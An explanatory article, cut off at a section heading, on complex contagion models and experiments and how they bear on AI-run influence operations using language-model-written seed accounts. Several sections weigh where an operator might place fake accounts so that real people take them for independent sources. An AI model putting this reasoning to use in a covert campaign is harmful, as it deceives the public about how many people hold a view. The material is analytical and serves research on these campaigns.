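# Complex contagion and the spread of AI-run influence operations

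## What is complex contagion?

A complex contagion is a behaviour, belief or message that people adopt only after several of their contacts have done so. A simple contagion, such as measles or a football score, can spread through a single contact. Sociologists developed the idea to explain why strikes, protest movements and unproven technologies spread differently from news and disease.

The idea is also relevant to influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. The people who run these operations often control many accounts, which strangers can mistake for many different people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the text for those accounts cheap to produce. Here, an operation is AI-run when language models write its content or also operate its accounts. Whether that content spreads among real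 people depends on how many sources a person needs before acting and where those sources are in the person's network.

### Networks, exposure and adoption

A network is a set of people or accounts and the links between them. Two people who share a link are contacts (much of the literature says "neighbours"), and a person's degree is the number of contacts they have. Clustering is the tendency of a person's contacts to be linked to one another. It is high in a village or a school class and low among the people someone has met on trains. A long tie links two people who share no contacts and are otherwise far apart in the network.

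Exposure means seeing a post. Adoption means taking up the behaviour, which online usually means reposting the message or repeating its claim. A post with a million views and no reposts has had a lot of exposure but no adoption, so reports on influence operations that count only views don't show whether anyone adopted the behaviour.

A seed account is one that posts a message at the start of its spread. In an influence operation, the operator controls the seed accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community based in Israel. Some of the seed accounts used the institute's own name and logo. Others seemed to belong to everyday users but mainly posted the institute's articles.

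### One source or several

Suppose that each exposure has its own independent chance p of causing adoption. A person escapes one exposure with probability 1 − p and escapes n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of adopting after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 10 per cent, the chance of adoption is 10 per cent after one exposure, 19 per cent after two, 41 per cent after five and 65 per cent after ten. Each exposure adds a little less than the one before. The source of the exposures makes no difference, so ten messages from one friend have the same effect as one message from each of ten friends.

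Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex if a person must have contact with two or more sources before adopting it. They stress that sources and exposures are different and easily confused. Someone with a threshold of two who hears a claim ten times from the same friend has had ten exposures but only one source, and does not adopt the claim. Hearing it once from each of two friends is enough.

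People don't change abruptly at an exact threshold, so researchers also look for a less strict sign called social reinforcement, which is the extra effect of a second or later source beyond what independent exposures would produce. Suppose one source persuades 10 per cent of people and two sources persuade 40 per cent. Two independent exposures would persuade 19 per cent, so reinforcement accounts for the other 21 percentage points.

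Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for a second source. Some actions, such as strikes, work only when others join in. A surprising story is more credible when several people tell it, because it is less likely to be made up. A controversial act seems legitimate when friends already take part. People in a gathering also excite one another. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) ties the need for reinforcement especially to behaviours with substantial drawbacks or risks. Publicly endorsing a contested political claim may have both, unlike sharing a photograph of a cat, so credibility and legitimacy are probably the reasons that matter most for an influence operation. The need for reinforcement can also vary within one kind of content. Centola and Macy point out that people pass on some rumours at first hearing but wait for confirmation of others. Only tests on real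 platforms can settle which posts need reinforcement to spread.

A threshold can be a number or a share. An absolute threshold of two means two adopting contacts, however many other contacts the person has. A fractional threshold of a tenth means two adopting contacts for someone with twenty, and fifty for someone with five hundred. Which one applies depends on whether people who have not adopted exert any influence. A rumour may become believable once two people have told it, regardless of how many never mentioned it. With a new norm or a risky public stand, the hold-outs matter too. In *Complex contagions*, Centola calls them countervailing influences, since a person can read their silence as a sign that the behaviour is not widely accepted. The best-connected people are then the hardest to influence, because they have the most silent contacts. An operator's two seed accounts would meet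 an absolute threshold of two, but they would make up only 0.4 per cent of the contacts of someone with five hundred.

### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the classic threshold model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), adapting an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to exceed the drawbacks. A hothead may act alone, while a cautious citizen may need to see eighty people in the street before the risk of arrest seems small enough.

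Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them.

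Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule. For a cascade to reach all N members of a group, the number of people with thresholds of L or less must be greater than L, for every L from 0 to N − 1. In the altered crowd the rule fails at L = 1, since only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. Granovetter put the same process into an equation. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then

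r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. If 60 per cent have joined so far, the next round includes everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or below. Critical mass is the number of initial adopters above which this process carries on by itself.

Crowds without exactly one person at each threshold can be fragile too. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only their width. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to around six. Just past that value, it jumped to nearly 100. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent of them contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. About half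 of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the average crowd in that city appears ready to riot.

Macy and Evtushenko found that this sensitivity depends partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. When people in their model acted slightly at random, small gaps in the distribution affected outcomes less. Granovetter's warning that the size of a cascade is a poor guide to what individuals think holds up better, and it applies directly to influence operations. Many people may have been ready to repeat a message that went nowhere because nobody was ready to be second. A message can also spread widely through a population that mostly had little interest in it, if that population happened to include a run of low thresholds.

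### When one adopter can start a cascade

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see everyone else, but people on a social platform mainly see their own contacts. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each person a randomly drawn set of contacts and a threshold expressed as a fraction of those contacts, and worked out when a single adopter can set off a cascade through a sizeable share of a very large network.

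In a sparse random network hardly anybody next to a lone seed has a second contact who has adopted. The first people to follow must therefore be willing to move after one contact. Someone with k contacts is willing if their threshold is 1/k or lower, and Watts calls such people vulnerable. Write p_k for the share of people who have k contacts, ρ_k for the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z for the average number of contacts. Large cascades become possible when

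Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z,

where the sum runs over all values of k.

Dividing both sides by z gives something like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A link picked at random leads to a person with k contacts with probability k·p_k/z, because people with more contacts are at the end of more links. That person is vulnerable with probability ρ_k and, on adopting, opens up k − 1 further links. If each link leads on average to more than one new link, the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that spans the network, and a seed connected to that cluster can start adoption spreading through it.

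More connections do not always help a cascade spread. If everyone has a threshold of 0.18, a value Watts used, one adopter can sway only people with five contacts or fewer. On a random network, the cascade condition then holds only when the average number of contacts is between about one and just under six. Below that range, the network is split into disconnected pieces. Above it, most people have too many contacts who have not adopted for one adopter to sway them. Near the upper limit, cascades are very rare but enormous. In one batch of 1,000 simulated trials there, only one seed set off a cascade through nearly the entire network, so a few hundred trials could easily have made the network look immune. Nothing distinguished that seed beforehand from the ones that failed.

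In Watts's model, cascades begin among people who adopt after a single contact has adopted, and only later reach those who need several. If everyone needs more than one, a small group of initial adopters in a sparse random network can't start a cascade because their contacts don't overlap. The behavior then spreads only in a network where early adopters share contacts.

### Long ties and wide bridges

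In "The Strength of Weak Ties" (1973), Granovetter argued that anything that spreads between people reaches more of them, and travels further, through acquaintances than through close friends. Friends tend to know the same people and hear the same things, while an acquaintance often belongs to another circle. In 1998 Watts and the mathematician Steven Strogatz added that very few links between circles are needed. Moving a small fraction of the links in a highly clustered network to random destinations sharply reduces the typical distance between any two people. A disease or a piece of news then spreads quickly through the whole network, because each of these long ties lets it start spreading in a new place.

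Centola and Macy argued that long ties do not help everything spread. They kept the Watts and Strogatz model but raised the threshold for adoption from one adopting contact to two or more. A long tie then carries the message to someone whose other contacts have not adopted, so that person has only one source and does not yet adopt. *The Theory of Complex Contagions*, an online companion to Centola's book on the subject, says that the signal "arrives alone". Each new long tie in these models also replaces a short one, which may have given someone a second source.

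On this account, the spread of a complex contagion depends on the width of bridges, meaning the number of links that connect one neighbourhood to the next. A long tie is a bridge one link wide. A wide bridge has several overlapping links, enough to put a member of one neighbourhood in contact with two or more people in the other.

In a simple example of complex contagion, twenty people numbered 1 to 20 form a circle, and each has the two nearest people on either side as contacts. Everyone has a threshold of two, meaning they adopt once two of their contacts have. Persons 1 and 2 are the seeds, who have adopted from the start. Persons 3 and 20 each have both seeds as contacts, so they adopt in the first step. Person 4 then has 2 and 3 as adopting contacts, and person 19 has 20 and 1, so they adopt next. Adoption continues in both directions, with one new person on each side at every step,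 and all twenty have adopted after nine steps.

Seeds at 1 and 11 convert nobody, because no one on the ring has both as contacts. Each of their contacts sees only one adopter and so never adopts. Seeds don't have to be adjacent to convert others. If they are up to four places apart, they still share a contact, who adopts and begins to fill the gap. At five places apart, they convert nobody.

When the clockwise front has reached persons 6 and 7, three links lead forward: 6 to 8, 7 to 8, and 7 to 9. Person 8 needs the links from both 6 and 7. Person 9 needs the link from 7 and then the support of 8. The contagion therefore needs all three links in the bridge, which is three links wide.

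Moving links at random can stop the spread in one direction. If the link from 6 to 8 is replaced by one from 6 to 13, persons 8 and 9 each have only one adopting contact, person 7, and the clockwise front stops. Person 13 doesn't adopt yet because 6 is their only adopting contact. Centola and Macy correctly write that on a ring like this the first moved link breaks the ring, but the people still form a chain, and the counterclockwise front continues along it. All twenty people adopt in eleven steps, compared with nine on the intact ring.

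If the link from 17 to 15 is also replaced with one from 17 to 10, both fronts of the contagion stop after five steps. By then there are twelve adopters, from person 16 round to person 7. Six of the eight people who haven't adopted have exactly one contact who has.

| Ring of twenty, seeds at 1 and 2 | One contact is enough | Two contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| No links moved | All adopt in 5 steps | All adopt in 9 steps |
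| One link moved | All adopt in 5 steps | All adopt in 11 steps |
| Two links moved | All adopt in 4 steps | Spread stops at 12 people |

The left-hand column assumes that contact always transmits. The same two moves that strand the complex contagion make the simple one faster.

When each person on a ring has more contacts, the ring can lose more links and still carry a complex contagion. If everybody has z contacts, the widest bridge between neighbourhoods on the ring contains z(z + 2)/8 links, and a contagion with an absolute threshold of a needs a(a + 1)/2 of them. For four contacts and a threshold of two, both formulas give three. With ten contacts the bridge has fifteen links and the contagion still needs only three, so random rewiring can move many links before it cuts the path. Long ties may then begin to help, but only when enough of them connect the same two neighbourhoods. A shortcut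 across the small ring takes three such links, and Centola and Macy put the probability that three random links form one close to zero, even with sixteen people.

Their larger simulations showed that the spread can fail abruptly. On a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, a moderate number of random links sped up a contagion with a threshold of two, but it stopped spreading once about 10 per cent of the links were random. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3 per cent. Each cascade reached either at least 99 per cent of the population or less than 1 per cent. In a network with a few very well-connected hubs and many sparsely connected people, moving roughly one link in a thousand was enough to stop almost every cascade at a threshold of two. The hubs did little to help, since most of their contacts still needed a second source.

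Researchers dispute how far these results apply to real networks. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) found that the advantage of clustering can reverse if people occasionally adopt after a single contact.

### From contacts to seed accounts

In all of these models, a seed is an ordinary member of the network whose contacts notice what it does and count it as one person. On the ring, two seeds convert everyone if they share a contact and nobody if they don't. An operator's few hundred accounts can act as seeds only if they are among a real person's contacts and that person takes them for separate people with views of their own. If the threshold is a fraction, the accounts must also make up more than a negligible share of everyone the person follows.

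Language models make it cheaper to give each account its own voice, but a distinct voice doesn't make an account part of anyone's social circle. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes coordinated campaigns as manufacturing the perceived distribution of opinion, or people's sense of how many others already agree. In complex contagion, whether a person reaches their threshold for adoption depends on this perception. But contagion models cannot show whether an operator's accounts can act as the several contacts that a complex contagion needs.

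## When does clustering help a contagion spread?

An operator with a few hundred seed accounts could scatter them across a platform or put them all in one close-knit community. Concentrating them makes sense if people wait for a second source before acting, as in Centola and Macy's models. If one source is often enough, scattered accounts reach more people, because concentrated accounts waste exposures on people who have already adopted. Later models suggest that the better choice depends heavily on how often people act on a single source.

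### The health-forum experiment

The best experimental evidence for clustering comes from *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010). Centola recruited 1,528 people from health-interest websites and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. The behaviour studied was registering for an online health forum that only participants could see. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Someone with three registered buddies got three emails and no other encouragement.

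Centola randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another. In the random networks, Centola shuffled the links to remove this overlap but kept everyone's number of buddies the same. The experiment used six matched pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people per network and six or eight buddies per person. Each run started from one randomly chosen seed person and lasted three weeks.

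On average, 53.77 per cent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26 per cent in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. A second email made people significantly more likely to register. A third had a smaller effect, and further emails had no detectable one, though few people received that many. People who registered after several emails were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15 per cent of those who registered after one email returned, compared with more than 30 per cent after two and 40 per cent after three.

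So clustering helped real people adopt a real, if undemanding, behaviour. But a strict threshold of two can't describe everyone in the experiment, because each run had only one seed and the first people to register had therefore heard from only one buddy.

### What a few early adopters change

Eckles and colleagues relaxed the strict model by letting someone with only one adopting contact adopt with a small probability q in each round, while two adopting contacts still guarantee adoption. They argue that this is closer to real behaviour, because even the studies that support complex contagion find substantial adoption after a single contact, and an additional adopting contact raises the rate less than fivefold.

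In the ring of twenty people with two links moved, the contagion left out eight people, six of whom had exactly one adopting contact. With q at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of those six adopts in the next round is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. One such adoption is enough to restart the spread and bring in all eight. Even a q as small as 5 per cent therefore turns a permanent stop into a delay of about four rounds on average.

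In a large network, long ties can more than make up for such delays. Eckles and colleagues analysed a ring of n people in which everyone keeps a link to the next person on either side and has, on average, two more links to random people. From two adjacent seeds, the contagion at first creeps along the ring through rare single-source adoptions. As the run of adopters grows, so does the number of long ties leading out of it. Once the run is somewhat longer than √n people, two of those ties probably end at the same distant person, who then has two sources and adopts. With high probability, everyone has adopted within

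(4√n / q)(log log n)²

rounds. The clustered ring, where all four of a person's links go to near neighbours, needs at least about n/4 rounds. In a very large network, the long ties therefore win if q is much greater than 1/√n, a value that shrinks as the network grows. In simulations with 1,000 people, an earlier version of the paper by Eckles and colleagues put the crossover at a q of just 0.0074, or less than 1 per cent.

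The result also held in simulations on real social networks, including 175 villages in rural China and the Facebook networks of 40 American colleges. In every set of networks, with q at 5 per cent, moving a tenth of the links to random destinations shortened the average time the contagion took to reach 90 per cent of people. Adding random links also sped up the spread more than adding links between people who already shared contacts. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 per cent more links at random sped it up more than adding 25 per cent more between people with shared contacts. The effect went in the same direction when q was only 0.1 per cent, and when people needed half their contacts to adopt first.

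However, long ties have an advantage only when adoption is somewhat lasting, as with a purchase that is hard to undo. If adopters keep reconsidering and readily drop the behaviour, the run of adopters breaks up before its long ties can spread the behaviour further. Eckles and colleagues say this is why Centola and Macy's own test with inexact thresholds still favoured clustering.

Long ties can help even under a strict threshold, if they don't replace the short ones. *Complex Contagion and The Weakness of Long Ties in Social Networks* examines networks of n people in which everyone keeps their local links and gains two long ones. If the extra links go to uniformly random people on a ring, the contagion needs at least on the order of √n / log n rounds to spread. On a grid where nearer people are more likely to receive the extra links, it needs only a power of log n, which is far fewer in a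 large network. Centola and Macy's models replace short ties with long ones, but a campaign can't do that to a platform, and the communities it might target already have both kinds.

*How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* (Sassine and Rahmandad, 2024) examined how far a contagion spreads as well as how fast. It too found that even a low chance of adopting after one contact gives random networks the advantage. An earlier version, *How network structure impacts socially reinforced diffusion?* (Sassine, 2020), found that this advantage grows with the size of the network. But the advantage also depends on how long people stay engaged, because a second source may take a long time to arrive on a random network. By then, the person may have lost interest or the first adopter may have stopped posting. The 2024 paper concludes that clustering mainly helps when repetition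 matters and people lose interest quickly. That may well describe social media feeds, where new posts soon bury old ones.

### Reach against reinforcement

Eckles and colleagues mostly assumed that two adopting contacts guarantee adoption, but real people often ignore even several friends. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, let both probabilities vary. Let c be the number of different adopters a person has been exposed to so far, and i the number at which reinforcement begins. The chance of adopting at each exposure is

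p(c) = p₁ if 1 ≤ c < i, and p₂ if c ≥ i.

Someone who has met no adopters cannot adopt. The contagion is simple if p₁ and p₂ are equal, and follows the strict threshold model if p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1. Everyone has k contacts, and each adopter influences others for T rounds and then stops.

Suppose everyone has eight contacts, reinforcement begins at two, and two adjacent people are the seeds. On a large random network, the seeds have 14 other contacts, each of whom almost certainly knows only one seed. On a clustered ring, they have only eight, but six of those know both seeds. Clustering therefore trades reach for reinforcement, since the random network gives 14 people a p₁ chance of adopting, while the ring gives six people a p₂ chance and two a p₁ chance.

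On a random network, p₂ hardly matters, because few people meet a second adopter until the contagion is already widespread. What matters is whether each adopter converts at least one of their k − 1 remaining contacts on average, which requires p₁ to be at least

p₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

With eight contacts and one round of influence, p₁* is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If adopters stay influential for five rounds, it falls to about 3 per cent.

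On the ring, reinforcement can make up for a low p₁. With a threshold of two and one round of influence, two adjacent seeds produce on average

2p₁ + (k − 2)[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

new adopters in the first round. The first term covers the people who know one seed, and the second covers those who know both. As a rough guide, the contagion needs this number to be at least two, so that the seeds replace themselves. Wan and colleagues found that the ring usually needs more than that, because the contagion can advance only at its two ends and a few refusals can stop it there.

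Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of adopting a behaviour from one source (p₁) and a 100 per cent chance from two (p₂). On the random network, each adopter converts an average of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 others, so the contagion dies out almost at once. On the ring, the two seeds produce about six adopters in the first round, and those adopters share contacts further along. In the simulations, this behaviour spread on the clustered network but did not spread when half the links were random.

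If p₁ is 20 per cent and p₂ is 25 per cent, two sources persuade 40 per cent of people, whereas two independent exposures at the lower rate would persuade 36 per cent. This is by definition a complex contagion, yet it spreads better on the random network, where each adopter converts an average of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 others. On the ring, the simulated contagion tended to stall, even though two seeds produce 2.8 expected adopters. The four percentage points added by reinforcement were too few to make up for the lost reach.

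Wan and colleagues ran 100 simulations on each kind of network for every combination of p₁ and p₂ they tested, with p₂ at least as high as p₁. Sometimes the behaviour spread on only one kind of network, and sometimes on neither. When it spread fully on both, it spread faster on the random one. Clustered networks reached at least 5 per cent more of the population than random ones only when p₂ was at least about 1.9 times p₁. They did so in at most 22 per cent of the parameter space, a maximum reached when people had ten contacts each, the threshold was two and influence lasted one round. That share shrank when influence lasted longer or the threshold was higher. It also shrank when people had more contacts, except in networks where they had very few.

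The 22 per cent figure is a share of possible combinations, all counted equally, and nobody knows how real behaviours are distributed among them. Wan and colleagues also argue that studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio of p₂ to p₁ above two. This empirical argument is stronger, though it depends on which behaviours researchers have been able to study. Eckles and colleagues give an upper limit of five for each additional adopter, which leaves more room for clustering to help.

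The model can also account for Centola's experiment. Wan and colleagues simulated it with similar networks, one seed and a threshold of two. The contagion spread better on clustered networks for some values of p₁ and p₂ and on random ones for others. Several features of the original design favoured clustering. People had few buddies, an email invitation probably didn't hold their attention for long, and the networks were grids, where a contagion can get around people who refuse. For intermediate values, either kind of network could do better in a single run, so six pairs of networks are a fairly small sample. The experiment is still good evidence that some behaviours spread better on clustered networks.

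A network can also be partly clustered and partly random. For some values near the boundary, such as a p₁ of 10 per cent and a p₂ of 50 per cent, the behaviour spread further on a ring with some of its links moved than on either the intact ring or the fully random network. Real social networks, with tight groups and some long ties between them, look more like this mixture.

### Costly, risky and contested behaviour

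Defenders of clustering can reply that the behaviours they care about have a p₁ close to zero. Registering for a forum is easy, and Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for behaviours that are costly, difficult or contrary to existing norms. A higher threshold also makes it harder for long ties to spread a behaviour faster than clustering does. In the analysis by Eckles and colleagues, long ties need a q on the order of n^(−1/θ) to do so, where n is the number of people in the network and θ is the threshold. In a network of a million people, that is 0.1 per cent for a threshold of two, 1 per cent for three and about 6 per cent for five.

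*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* supports this reply without assuming a threshold. In its model, people sometimes copy their contacts and sometimes choose whichever norm benefits them more, given what those around them do. New norms spread like a simple contagion when following them is easy and people are not very conformist. When following them is hard and people are very conformist, new norms spread slowly at first, and their growth depends on early adopters being close together.

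Facebook provides some evidence too. In March 2013 the Human Rights Campaign, an American civil rights organisation, asked people to change their profile picture to a red and pink equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. Nearly three million people did so within a week. As Centola recounts, the Facebook researchers Bogdan State and Lada Adamic found that people typically shared popular photos after a single contact, while most changed their profile picture only after several friends had. Both actions take seconds, so the difference probably lies in the social risk of changing the picture, since some of a supporter's friends were likely to disagree.

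Populations with strict thresholds can also exist, at least among machines. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), simulated agents running on language models adopted a belief only when it was reinforced, and then always did. Near the point where spread becomes possible, clustered networks produced significantly larger cascades than random ones. But every model discussed here predicts that clustering helps under these conditions, and the result is little evidence of how often people behave this way.

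Long ties that carry a complex contagion may carry it in only one direction. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found that many routes between communities are one-way, although every link in their model is mutual. With a threshold of two, moving one link can let a contagion pass from the first community to the second but not back. The pattern becomes stronger as people need more reinforcement, and it persists when some people adopt below their threshold. A claim may therefore be unable to spread from one community to another, even if it could easily have spread the other way.

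The case for clustering is weaker for behaviours that stay visible. A changed profile picture can influence friends for weeks, whereas a like soon disappears from view. In the model by Wan and colleagues, if adopters stay influential indefinitely, almost any p₁ above zero lets the behaviour spread fully on both clustered and random networks, and it spreads faster on random ones. So even if people usually waited for several friends before adopting the equals sign, it may still have benefited from long ties, because some people may not have waited.

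### A cheap repost and an open endorsement

Both sides expect much the same when a post takes little effort or risk to share, such as a joke or a striking picture. Some people will pass it on after seeing it once, so long ties should carry it between communities and a second source should add fairly little. The required chance, p₁*, can be very small when people have many contacts. It is only about 0.5 per cent with 200 contacts each and one round of influence. Concentrating seed accounts in one community would then mostly show the same post to the same people. The main exception is a post that needs some repetition but quickly drops out of view, because a second source in another part of the network may come too late.

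The predictions differ for open endorsement of a disputed claim, made under one's own name and in front of friends who may object. If p₁ is practically zero, scattered seed accounts achieve nothing, but seeds placed in one community might start local adoption if real people there take them for several independent contacts. Adoption should then stop at the edge of the community unless a wide bridge leads out of it. Eckles and colleagues would also expect local growth at first, because their model starts from adjacent seeds. But they would expect that a few people will endorse the claim after seeing only one contact do so, and that several long ties from the growing group will eventually reach the same person elsewhere. On their account, a claim that has stayed inside one community for some time may still gain adopters outside it.

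People can also take an endorsement back. If friends object and early adopters delete their posts, the group of adopters may never grow large enough for its long ties to matter, and clustering regains its advantage. A campaign for a disputed claim would then also have to keep its first supporters from withdrawing.

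## Does online content need repeated exposure to spread?

Most people ignore most posts, so even a simple contagion usually needs many exposures to spread online. If each exposure has an independent 1 per cent chance of persuading someone, that person needs 69 exposures for an even chance of being persuaded. To show that a contagion is complex, researchers must therefore find social reinforcement. They have looked for it in experiments and in records of ordinary posting. The experiments are much easier to interpret.

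### Bots with friendly hashtags

*Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that resembled an influence operation with harmless aims. Students at the Technical University of Denmark created 39 Twitter bots (accounts run by software) and presented them as ordinary people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The bots followed many users, some of whom followed them back, and gained about 25,000 followers in all. Many people followed several bots, so the researchers could compare the effect of one source with that of several.

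In November and early December 2014, the bots spread eight hashtags that had not appeared on Twitter before. Most promoted something healthy or pleasant, such as getting a flu jab or high-fiving a stranger, and one carried a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. Because the hashtags were new, followers were unlikely to have picked them up elsewhere.

The researchers knew which tweets the bots had sent but not which ones their followers had seen. They assumed that a follower sees each tweet with probability q and repeated the analysis for many values of q. In their simple model, every tweet seen has an independent chance ρ of leading to a retweet. After N tweets, the chance of a retweet is therefore

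1 − (1 − ρq)^N.

Their complex model counts bots instead of tweets. A bot that has sent a tweets reaches the follower at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^a. If q is 20 per cent, three tweets give a bot a 49 per cent chance of getting through. The chance of a retweet then depends on κ, the number of different bots that got through:

ρ_l + (ρ_h − ρ_l) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from a low chance, ρ_l, to a high one, ρ_h. It is steepest at κ₀, which acts as a soft threshold, and w sets how abrupt the rise is.

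Mønsted and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, on which lower scores are better. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than ten points as very strong evidence. The complex model scored better at every value of q, and over most of the range the gap was far larger than ten points. It was widest when q was around 50 per cent and small when q was below 10 per cent. Such low values are plausible, because people who follow hundreds of accounts may well miss nine tweets in ten.

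The scores are also weaker evidence for a threshold than they seem. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many. Additional tweets therefore added less than independent exposures would have, which is the opposite of reinforcement. The complex model may have done better mainly because it did not count repeat tweets from the same bot. Mønsted and colleagues did not test a third model in which each new bot has an independent chance of persuading someone, which might also have fitted well. The bots' followers also chose how many bots to follow, and someone who followed five may have been readier to retweet strangers.

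The experiment still gives good reason to count sources separately from messages. But it took place on Twitter in 2014, and few people had reason to object to its messages.

### Political hashtags

Earlier evidence suggested that repetition matters more for political content. Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, collected over three billion tweets from more than 60 million users between August 2009 and January 2010. They defined a user's contacts as the people that user had mentioned by username in at least three tweets. For each of the 500 hashtags with the most users, they calculated p(k), the share of people with k contacts already using the hashtag who adopted it before another contact did.

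If every new contact had the same independent chance of persuading anyone, p(k) would be flat. The average curve rose to a peak of about 2 per cent at two to four contacts and then declined. The rise looks like social reinforcement, and the decline doesn't rule it out, because people who have ignored a hashtag from ten contacts are probably harder to persuade than most.

Romero and colleagues measured each curve's stickiness and persistence. Stickiness is the height of the curve's peak. Persistence is the area under the curve divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains it, so it is high when later exposures remain nearly as effective as those at the peak. Political hashtags, such as one about American health care reform, were unusually persistent, whereas people who hadn't adopted conversational hashtags such as #cantlivewithout after a few exposures rarely did so later.

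Romero and colleagues suggested that political hashtags are riskier to use because they can alienate friends. The networks of early users fit this explanation. Among the first 500 people to use a political hashtag, the average person had 2.55 links to the others, compared with 1.41 for all hashtags. There were also 935 triangles, or sets of three people who are all linked, compared with 384. A complex contagion should spread well in such close-knit groups.

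However, sports hashtags were also unusually persistent, even though supporting a baseball team usually carries little social risk. Another possible explanation is that fans and party supporters have many contacts who share their interests and would have used the same hashtag anyway. Romero and colleagues used the curves to predict adoption and did not claim that the curves showed influence. They also studied only hashtags that had become popular, so their results do little to explain why most hashtags fail.

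### Coupons from one friend or two

*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) provides the strongest evidence so far that a second source has an extra effect. The researchers studied a mobile network of 48 million users and counted people as friends if they had called or texted each other during a three-month period. Some customers, called seeds, were encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. The researchers randomised whether other people had one or two seeds as friends, then recorded who redeemed a coupon within seven days. Each seed's coupon had a unique code, so the researchers could trace its spread. People were not automatically notified when a friend used a coupon and could learn of it only through contact with that friend.

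Four codes leaked to an online community, where strangers used them. After the researchers removed the affected cases, 2,502,187 people remained.

The average person in the data had 0.71 encouraged friends but only 0.08 who went on to redeem a coupon. Comparing people by how many of their friends had redeemed one would be misleading, because keen users of mobile data may have keen friends. Lee and colleagues therefore used the random encouragement as an instrument. They estimated how much it raised friends' use of the coupon, then measured how people responded to only that part of their friends' use. The method assumes that encouraging a friend affects a person only through the friend's adoption.

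Lee and colleagues found that one adopting friend raised a person's chance of adopting by 1 percentage point, and two raised it by 6. Two independent exposures would have raised it by about 2, so reinforcement accounts for the other 4 points. The effect of two friends has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the plausible range is roughly 3.6 to 8.4 points, well above 2. The researchers express the result as a reinforcement factor of 3.08, meaning each of two adopting friends was about three times as persuasive as a friend acting alone. The same pattern appeared within six hours, with increases of 0.2 points for one friend and 1.1 for two.

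A cruder comparison, which counts encouraged friends whether or not they redeemed the coupon, relies on fewer assumptions. In one such check, having one encouraged friend raised adoption by 0.07 percentage points and having two raised it by 0.40. The effects are small because few encouraged friends used the coupon, but the second friend still added far more than the first.

Lee and colleagues compared their study with twelve earlier ones, none of which had randomised the number of exposures. Centola's health-forum experiment, for example, randomised the shape of the network instead. The coupon results correspond to a p₁ of about 1 per cent and a p₂ of about 5 per cent in the notation of Wan and colleagues. That ratio of about 5 is well above the roughly 1.9 at which clustering began to help clearly in their model, although they argued that such high ratios are rare.

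The appendix by Lee and colleagues suggests that a marketer would gain little by giving coupons to pairs of friends so that people who know both are exposed twice. If each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of using the coupon, both use it only 1 per cent of the time. Even then, few people would be exposed twice, since only 2.2 per cent of those in the relevant groups had ties to both recipients.

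By a rough calculation from these figures, of 100,000 people who know at least one seed in a pair, about 98 would adopt because of the only seed they know. Another four would know both seeds but adopt after only one of them had, and one would adopt because both had. An operator's seed accounts always post, so the 10 per cent adoption rate for seeds doesn't apply to them. But even if every seed adopted, double exposure would produce only about 12 per cent of the adoptions at this level of overlap.

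In the coupon experiment, friends also had more influence on a person when the two had more friends in common. That fits Centola and Macy's emphasis on close-knit groups, but it also means the estimates describe real friends and may not apply to strangers.

### Why ordinary posting records mislead

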